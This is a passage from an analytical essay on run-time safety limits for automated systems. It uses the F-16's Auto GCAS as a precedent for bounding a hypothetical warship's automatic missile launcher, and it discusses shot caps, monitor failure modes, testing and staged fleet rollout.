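Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The company developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), whose *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 F-16s and 12 pilots. Both counts are probably several years old. AFRL, itself one of the developers, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from flying an F-16 into the ground, which have made up three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The system has clearly saved people, but neither count includes needless pull-ups or crashes it failed to prevent. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to two more types of jet.

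A run-time limit like this protects a pilot on a training flight exactly as it would in war, so it can build up a track record over years of peacetime flying even if the mode it guards has none.

But avoiding the ground is an unusually easy problem, because terrain is fixed, no one disguises it, and pulling up is almost always safe. Air defense has no equally safe fallback, since holding fire is safe only if the approaching object is harmless.

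### Limits for a launcher

The *Alder*'s automatic launcher could have four limits, all enforced by a separate computer:

| Limit | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Area | No shots into the airliner corridor | Positions of the ship and the track |
| Time | Automatic firing ends after 20 minutes unless the captain renews it | A clock |
| Target class | Only tracks faster than 250 meters a second and lower than 100 meters | Speed and height from the radar |
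| Number of shots | Four, then an officer must renew | A counter |

The system falls back to officer approval while the decoys keep working. The target class depends on measured speed and height instead of a library label, so a mistake in the new threat library can't change it. If a runaway launcher would otherwise fire eight missiles before an officer stopped it, the cap would limit it to four. If all ten ships had the same fault, they could still fire 40 missiles in total.

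Published work on run-time limits mostly concerns immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also checks whether a command would take a car into a restricted area or leave too little of its budget to finish the trip. A launcher's monitor could similarly check whether a shot would leave enough missiles for the next attack.

Crews could test these limits openly without revealing the reserve mode to an enemy. With the firing key removed and the radar on its patrol frequencies, a test program could issue thousands of forbidden launch orders while the crew counted how many the monitor blocked. Because the monitor applies the same checks to every order, 3,000 blocked orders would also be evidence that it would block forbidden orders from the reserve mode. That evidence would be weaker if the reserve mode sent the monitor unusual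 radar data or slowed down a computer they shared.

However, the enemy might learn the limits. If it knows the launcher stops after four shots, it can send four cheap drones ahead of its missiles. The navy can avoid this by exercising the mechanism with different limits from the ones it would use in war.

### What the limits miss and what they wrongly block

A friendly jet flying fast and low toward the *Alder*, outside the airliner corridor, is within every bound in the table. If the software labels it a missile, the limits will allow the first shot. A cap on shots wouldn't have prevented either of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, because in each case the first engagement destroyed the aircraft.

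Limits reduce the risk to friendly aircraft, but by less than the share of flights they rule out may suggest. Patriot wrongly engaged one friendly flight in 20,500. Suppose limits had ruled out 95% of friendly flights as targets. If the mistakes had been spread evenly over all flights, the rate would have fallen to one in 410,000, close to what Patriot needed. But software is most likely to mistake an aircraft for a missile when the aircraft flies like one, and the limits still allow it to engage those flights. If 60% of the mistakes had been within the limits, the rate would have fallen only to about one in 34,000.

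A limit can also block a legitimate defense. Suppose six missiles will reach the *Alder* in 83 seconds, and the launcher fires two interceptors at each, one every five seconds. Without a cap, the twelfth interceptor leaves 55 seconds after the first. If the launcher stops after every four shots and an officer takes an extra 15 seconds to renew its authority, the twelfth leaves after 85 seconds, when the missiles have hit. A cap of twelve would avoid this delay, but it would not help against the runaway launcher, because the officer stops that after eight shots anyway.

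The right cap therefore depends on the size of the attack. In 2003 Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew constantly, so a tight cap would probably have done little harm. Engineers could program the software to raise the cap when it counts many incoming missiles, but then jamming that creates false tracks would also raise the cap. It seems safer to leave that decision to an officer, who can make it before the attack begins.

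The monitor may also share a faulty sensor with the launcher. A false radar track can have a plausible speed and height, so the monitor would confirm the launcher's mistake. A clock and a counter don't have this weakness, but they use the least information about the target. An infrared camera could provide an independent check. If one in 100 of the launcher's targets is a false track, and the camera wrongly confirms one in 50 of those, false tracks that pass the check would make up only one in 5,000 of the launcher's targets. But if fog hides one in ten real missiles from the camera, the check would also block a tenth of the ship's legitimate shots.

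Engineers must also decide what happens when the monitor loses its own data. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain map, according to AFRL, and switches off when a supporting system fails, leaving the pilot to fly. Wartime jamming could therefore remove the protection when pilots are busiest. If a launcher's monitor switches off, nothing limits automatic firing. If it blocks every shot instead, the ship must rely on decoys and jamming. Returning to officer approval is probably the least bad choice, but it fails if the attack is too fast for an officer to respond to.

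### Switching on a few ships first

A commander can also limit how many units run a new mode at once. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a prototype American combat drone, crashed because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot, according to its manufacturer's president in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. If a whole fleet had been running that autopilot, the same fault could have put every aircraft at risk.

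Staged activation works best against a fault that affects every unit in the same way. If the crisis library labels a common friendly radar as hostile, the first ship to load it will probably reveal the error within minutes, so the other nine can hold off loading it. Staged activation is less reliable for faults that appear by chance. If a fault has a 20% chance of appearing on any one ship in the first hour, a first stage of two ships will reveal it only 36% of the time. Two ships also can't reveal most problems between ships, because they form only one of the 45 pairs in a group of ten. The commander should decide beforehand what would stop the rollout, because odd reports are easy to explain away during an attack.

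The main drawback of a trial is the loss of surprise. If an enemy needs three hours to counter a new radar mode, a one-hour trial on two ships uses up a third of the time in which the rest of the fleet could have benefited from it. Settings that transmit nothing, such as a library or an identification rule, give the enemy nothing to record, so two ships can run them in shadow a day early.
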